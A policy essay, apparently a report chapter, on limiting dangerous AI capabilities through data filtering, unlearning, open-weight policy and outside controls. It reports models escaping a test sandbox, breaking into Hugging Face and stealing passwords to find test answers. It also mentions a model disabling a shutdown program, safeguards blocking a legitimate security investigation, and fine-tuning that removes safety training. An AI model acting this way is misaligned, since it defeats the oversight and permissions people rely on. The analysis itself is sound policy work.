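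However, the test may exaggerate the problem. Claude had instructions to write questions that a non-expert could easily answer when given the abstract, so the models mostly needed to read carefully. They did not have to find the right paper, combine several sources or notice an error. O'Brien and colleagues add that the model gives only limited extra help to a person who can search for the information without it.

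Searching well also takes some knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers in their field more easily than non-experts, and that the same may be true of language models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. If a filtered model with a browser did much worse than an unfiltered one on long, realistic tasks, filtering would still be valuable for agents that are online.

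### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Most earlier research used unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it. One such method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when it processes text on a forbidden subject. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody altered the weights. It also stopped the models from answering questions when the abstract was in the prompt, which filtering could not do.

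The researchers got their best results by combining the two methods. But a user can remove circuit breaking with a little fine-tuning and then supply the missing text, and no model they tested withstood the fine-tuning and the supplied text together. To explain why circuit breaking is so easy to remove, they cite Jain and colleagues, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, which a little further training can bring back.

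Some developers have tried to prevent this with tamper-resistant training, which prepares a model for later attempts to change it. Researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams attacked these defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

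O'Brien and colleagues left one tamper-resistant method, TAR, out of their comparison because it had done so badly in outside tests. It resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and general abilities. A developer is unlikely to adopt a safeguard that makes its model noticeably worse.

The gap between claims and outside results is partly due to the choice of attacks. A defence can hold against one kind of fine-tuning and fail against another, or fail when the attacker changes a setting. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common set of tests to make comparisons fairer, and found that current defences added after the main training were largely unsuccessful. Whether a base model or its finished version was more resistant differed between Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families, so a developer can't safely assume that a result from another company's model applies to its own.

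O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their models false biology, using papers that Claude had rewritten to include errors. This slowed later retraining slightly but often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess the answers.

*DETER* (2026), published in November, moves the suppression of unwanted knowledge into the main training. Used alone, suppression conflicts with ordinary training, which teaches the model the same material. Filtering out the relevant documents reduces this conflict, and in a model with 113 million weights, combining the two methods did substantially less damage to general performance relative to the protection it gave. The researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and their largest model had about a billion weights,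 so they do not claim that the method would work for real hazards in larger models.

### Why hacking and planning are harder to leave out

Filtering suits knowledge that appears in few documents and that most users never need. A model can explain vaccines or help with a biology exam without training on specialist papers about altering viruses. Filtering is therefore most practical for biological weapons, where the weakest-actor argument is also strongest.

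Filtering training data works less well for general behaviour. Two other research groups removed toxic and other harmful text, and some of their models became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model needs precise facts to help with a scientific task, but not to be rude or comply with a harmful request. They add that it may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. This fits the results so far.

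Hacking falls somewhere between the two. It involves specialist knowledge, but a programmer who fixes a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem. Bengio and colleagues point to a commercial difficulty, which is that customers value strong coding ability that is also useful for attacks. In an online discussion of his results, O'Brien called filtering for hacking "plausibly difficult", but said he had once expected the same of biology.

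GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 entirely through further training, which suggests he may be right about the difficulty. Even if a developer removed every hacking manual from the original data, the model might therefore still learn much of the skill of hacking as it practised programming. Filtering also can't remove the code a user asks the model to examine, such as the Firefox changes in Epoch's test.

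Autonomy and planning are even less suited to filtering, because no particular set of documents teaches them. A model can learn to break a job into steps from recipes, repair manuals and program code, and then improve by practising long tasks. Removing all of that would make it useless as an agent. A biology filter also would not have prevented the accidents described in earlier sections, because Ash did not need virology to erase its email set-up, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 did not need it to disable a shutdown program.

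### Whether it will work in larger models

Anthropic reported similar success with filtering soon after *Deep Ignorance* appeared, according to O'Brien. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data was less successful, possibly because it removed only about half of the relevant biological material, while O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught nearly all the relevant documents in its test. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filter may matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish enough of them to compare filters.

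*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a more precise method, which removes individual words or fragments instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the researchers warned that this trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that a filter missed, or from a few examples in a prompt. They called for tests on models with more than seven billion weights. GLM-5.2 has about 100 times as many weights as O'Brien and colleagues' models, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

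A very capable model might not need the missing passages. A reader of O'Brien's post argued that such a model could work out how to build a bomb from general physics and chemistry, even if it had never seen instructions. Preventing that would mean removing ordinary science too, or weakening the model's reasoning. The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention. But the objection becomes stronger as models improve, and Casper and colleagues list the emergence of dangerous abilities from harmless data as an open question.

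Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in all, and several of the others also affect how much a developer can rely on filtering. The filter has to work in every language the model learns, and on images as well as text. Attackers can also alter a model in ways that researchers have barely tested against these defences, such as merging it with another model or distilling it. When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release.

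Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights alone that one model descends from another. If this technique became reliable, it could help Hugging Face find altered copies of a model it had decided to remove, although it would not find copies on private machines.

Casper and colleagues also discuss ways of releasing a model without giving users full access to its weights. A developer could keep some of the weights on its own servers, so that every copy had to contact those servers to run. This would let the developer cut users off, but it would slow the model down, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing weights. The developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form and let users run them only on inputs it has encrypted. Existing methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, less than a hundredth the size of those O'Brien and colleagues trained.

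## What remains of the plan to limit power instead of capability

A developer can keep some knowledge out of a model's weights, but once it publishes them, it can't control what people connect the model to. This rules out the plan to let AI become more capable while limiting its power only if the plan relies on the developer to set the limits. The organisations that run agents can also set limits, as can the banks, websites, laboratories and cloud companies that agents must deal with.

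### Who sets the limit

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to manage its appointments. The model's developer could refuse to serve any agent that can open patient records. The hospital could connect the agent to the calendar but not to the records. Or the records system could require a doctor's approval before it releases or changes a file, whoever makes the request.

The objection to the plan assumes that weights spread, that nobody can reverse the spread, and that somebody will eventually give a model access to everything they have. Once an open-weight model can do a job, people can use it to avoid the developer's limits. A developer can lose control even earlier, as when OpenClaw's users connected closed models to whatever they liked.

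The hospital's limit works as well on a downloaded model as on a closed one, because the hospital owns the calendar and the records. Another hospital may be careless, but it can only hand over what it holds. Limits of this kind are good at preventing accidents, but they do nothing to stop someone who wants to cause harm, because he runs the agent himself.

The designers of a limit in the records system can accept the weakest-actor argument and assume that somebody has given a capable agent every tool he owns. They then only have to ask whether that agent can get past the check. Capability matters again at this point, because a better model may find a flaw in the software or deceive the doctor.

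| Who sets the limit | What defeats it | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | An equally good open-weight model, or a third-party scaffold | Delay misuse of the newest models |
| The organisation running the agent | Careless staff, or an owner who wants to do harm | Prevent accidents with its own data and equipment |
| The systems the agent acts on | An agent that can break in or deceive the people in charge | Stop misuse of any model that can't |

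### The case for controlling power

To limit AI's power, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on the organisations that run it and the systems it acts on, so open weights damage their position less than the objection suggests. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. In the loss of control it describes, growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing, but they want to stop AI systems from gaining power as it does. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that this is possible with a very capable system, so they try instead to make sure it will use its power well.

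Narayanan and Kapoor take their methods largely from ordinary engineering. An organisation can give a system the least access it needs, audit it, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install cut-offs that stop it automatically. They expect businesses to do much of this unprompted, because a badly controlled system makes expensive mistakes, and regulators can push businesses to do the rest. In their example, the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind the more careful Waymo partly because Cruise lost its licence. But people can run an agent at home without a licence, so regulators can't stop them in the same way.

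They would put the main defences against deliberate misuse outside the model. Someone preparing a phishing attack might ask one model to summarise a person's public profile and another to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful by itself, and the request for the email doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud. The GTG-1002 hackers split up their work the same way. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still catch the attack, whichever model wrote the message.

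Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people can get powerful AI, such as licences for developers or a ban on open weights. They think such policies would need ever harsher enforcement as training became cheaper. They also call these policies brittle, because if a country's safety depends on nobody else having a certain model, one leak or one cheaper training method removes the whole defence at once, and the country may have neglected its other defences. Limiting access also concentrates use on fewer models, so a flaw in one affects more products, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

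They restated the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck in AI and put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at "at most a few months". They concede that restricting access might help in the short run. The brittleness argument is a good reason not to rely on withheld weights alone, but it doesn't show that withholding them for a few months is useless. Open models can still share flaws, since thousands of published models descend from a few originals.

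### The replies

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI systems that predict sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided that they should. This weakens limits set by organisations, though less than the figure suggests, because a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan still decides what to do, and the chatbot can't prescribe anything. The danger is greater with agents like OpenClaw, because an employee can give one a work password.

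The AI Futures Project also accepts that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail later. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which protects people against common criminals but not against a leading intelligence agency that targets them. Governments that face such agencies also check the loyalty of their own staff. The group therefore thinks it is more important that a very capable AI not want to harm people. Open weights are a problem for this answer too, because someone who can fine-tune a copy can change its inclinations as well as its permissions.

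In a July 2026 accident at OpenAI, models used their capabilities to gain access that nobody had granted them, turning capability into power, which is the step Narayanan and Kapoor hope to block. OpenAI was testing the models on hacking tasks with their safeguards off, inside a sandbox whose only link to the internet was a server for downloading software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and got out, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems, collected passwords and copied parts of three datasets.

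But the barrier that failed was a single server, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it. The attack lasted about four days, including two of reconnaissance, which gave the defenders some time. A hacking test is also an unusual job to give an agent. The accident shows that limits set by the organisation running an agent can fail against current models, and that the target's own defences can still reduce the damage.

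Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument. They also admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever appeared. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult, because a government could stop new releases of open weights but not recall the old ones.

### The dispute of July 2026

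Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 turned these questions into a political fight. The US government was considering measures against Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July a group of companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft organised the letter, and Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first 25 signatories. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed after first staying out, Axios reported, but Anthropic did not.

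The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need to find flaws and simulate attacks with models comparable to those attackers use. They also said that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Hugging Face had just supplied their best example. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked much of Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in, Fortune (2026) reported, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. It estimated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this AI-assisted approach took hours instead of days. Running the model itself also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advised other companies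 to have such a model vetted before an incident, SC Media reported.

The example supports a narrower claim than the letter's. GLM-5.2 was useful because it would do the work, not because it was better than the closed models. Anthropic could have avoided the refusals by giving approved investigators a version with fewer safeguards, as it does for some partners with Mythos. But that would not have kept the passwords on Hugging Face's servers, and a company under attack can't wait for approval. Hugging Face and Nvidia also do business with people who run their own models, so they had a commercial interest in the lesson.

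Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing any weights. His second was that people would misuse powerful models.

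He asked for three measures:

- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Governments should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release.

All of these would slow the growth or spread of capability rather than limit what an agent may do, so they suit someone who doubts that limits on power are enough. The tests would matter most for open weights, because a developer can't recall published weights to correct a mistake. Amodei thought testing would have to be global and include China, which might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. But he didn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. If nobody may then publish its weights, mandatory testing would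 amount to a ban on some open-weight models, though not on the whole category.

Critics replied that cutting off chip sales mainly helps China's own chip industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. The two sides partly agree on distillation. The signatories defended the technique but wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, and Amodei wrote that he was asking for the same thing.

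Much of the argument was about motives. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies but denied that this was his aim. Companies on both sides stood to gain from the policies they supported, so their motives are weak evidence of who was right.

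The two sides disagree mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and each argues from the field that suits its case. The signatories wrote mostly about computer security, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then repair it. Amodei wrote about biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Narayanan and Kapoor expect existing controls on dangerous materials to work against attackers who use AI too. Their argument depends on attackers needing something they can't easily get, and Amodei doubts that they do.

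### Toner's adaptation buffer

If open-weight models follow closed ones after a few months, defenders know roughly what open models will soon be able to do. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would base a strategy on this warning. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* presents her case against relying on permanent restrictions, though she accepts that AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some people would try, and that one attack could be catastrophic.

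Her reason is that the best models get more expensive to train every year, while a model with any fixed ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore follow the best models by watching a few companies, but to keep a particular ability from everybody, it has to watch more people each year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and the authorities had to inspect anyone with a large plot of land.

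Toner uses the term adaptation buffer for the period between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and the time when that ability is widely available, which governments and companies should use to prepare. Against hacking, they could help power and water companies improve their security, build the best models into defensive software and plan for recovery after a large attack. Against pathogens, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed, more generally, reducing the expected harm from a given ability once it has spread.

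The buffer gets longer if developers delay open releases or researchers predict a dangerous ability earlier. Both give closed developers something useful to do. A company that limits a new model to trusted partners can't keep the ability from spreading, but it can let defenders start work before attackers have anything comparable.

### Whether four to seven months is enough

The lag in hacking ability is about four to seven months, which is long enough for some repairs. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. In May the WannaCry worm used the flaw to shut down computers in British hospitals and many other organisations. The NotPetya attack used it again in late June, fifteen weeks after the fix. NotPetya could also spread with stolen passwords, so it could infect some machines that had been updated. Still, many organisations had not installed the free, highly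 publicised update by then.

A four-month lag is only slightly longer than that, and in 2017 the fix already existed when that period began. Defenders who learn that a new model is good at hacking must first find the flaws, then write the fixes and get people to install them. Seven months is probably enough for a well-run software company, but much less likely to be enough for the schools, hospitals and small government offices that Narayanan and Kapoor consider poorly defended.

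Repairing old flaws is also not enough. GLM-5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours to turn Firefox's published code changes into a working attack. Once such a model is available to everyone, attackers can try the same with each new fix, and users who receive the update a week later are exposed for most of that week. Software makers would therefore gain more from using the buffer to speed up delivery permanently than from clearing a backlog of known flaws once.

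Medical defences are slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines that December. Eleven months was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Nobody can start on a vaccine for an engineered virus until they know what the virus is. A buffer of a few months is more useful for measures that work against many pathogens, such as masks and monitoring, but even those need factories, money and trained staff. The lag for biology might also differ from the lag for hacking.

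Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough, and she warns that there might be none if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

Governments may waste whatever time there is. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US federal government is bad at the patient work of building resilience, which requires passing laws and funding and coordinating many agencies. They think this makes it tempting to issue orders to a few AI companies, because the executive can do that alone. Their own strategy depends on a kind of government action that they say has been rare.

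### Hardware and cloud companies

At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 17.5 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a user would need three servers, with 24 chips in total. This leaves about 520 gigabytes for the text the model is working on and other temporary data.

Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, three servers cost $72 an hour, or about $12,000 a week. Rates vary with the contract and the supply of chips, but even at twice the price, a criminal gang or a state could easily afford it. A hobbyist probably couldn't, but hobbyists don't need to rent whole servers. A hosting company can share them among many customers and charge each one by the token, which is how people can use K3 for about a dollar a task.

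Most people can use a model as large as K3 only through somebody else's computers, so hosting companies are a useful place for controls. They receive the prompts and can close accounts. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that detecting misuse has "gone out the window" now that strong models can run on local hardware, but this is too pessimistic for a model of K3's size. Still, a banned customer can look for a host with weaker rules, perhaps in another country.

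A company that rents out bare hardware knows less. It can check a customer's identity and payment details and see how many chips they use, but it normally doesn't read what they run. Customers with medical or commercial secrets would object if it did. Twenty-four chips is also an ordinary order. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access for Chinese companies applies from a capacity of about 750 H100s, some thirty times as many. A threshold low enough to include everyone running K3 would also cover many harmless start-ups.

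Identity checks also fail when the identity is false. Scientists and weapons developers reached Claude through resellers and foreign servers, and they could rent chips the same way. An attacker who took over a company's cloud systems, as one of the ShinyHunters extortionists did, could run a model there at the victim's expense.

Running a smaller model requires the cooperation of fewer suppliers. At four bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would take up less than 400 gigabytes and fit on one eight-chip server, which a small company could buy outright. Users who accept much slower answers can also keep the weights in cheaper ordinary memory, as hobbyists did when they ran LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi. Hardware controls therefore work best against large models and fast or large-scale use, and they become less effective each time a smaller model matches the capability of a larger one.

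### Banks, laboratories and agent identification

A bank can limit what an agent does without knowing which model it runs on. It can cap daily transfers, delay large ones and ask the account holder to confirm them on a separate device. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. These checks protect against misuse by people as well as agents, so the money spent on them isn't wasted if fears about AI prove exaggerated.

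Checks by DNA suppliers, banks and users have gaps that a determined attacker will look for. The attacker can buy DNA from a company that doesn't screen its orders. A bank may be unable to tell an agent from its owner if the agent has the owner's passwords and uses the owner's browser. Confirmation on a separate device helps only if the agent can't read that device's messages, and many OpenClaw users had connected their messaging accounts to the agent. A person can also approve a fraudulent request because it sounds convincing.

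Agent identification would give websites more information about the agents that use them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, including ways to link an agent's actions to a person or company responsible for them. A website could then let an identified agent book a table, require its owner's consent for anything more serious, and report misconduct to someone who can stop it. The paper also discusses ways to undo an agent's actions.

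Identification would have helped Jack Luo, whose agent made him a dating profile he hadn't asked for. The site could have found out whose agent it was and asked him before publishing anything. It would also help a careful company whose agent goes wrong, because victims would know whom to call.

Identification offers much less protection against an agent whose owner wants to hide, who can leave it out and let the agent browse as though it were a person. A website can prevent this only by making every visitor prove who they are, which would take away much of people's privacy and still fail when someone steals an identity. The ClawHavoc attackers were already collecting passwords and API keys, and attackers would have the same reason to steal agent credentials. Identification also shows who is responsible for an agent, but not what the agent is about to do. Before an irreversible action, such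 as shipping a dangerous piece of DNA, the supplier still has to check what is being ordered.
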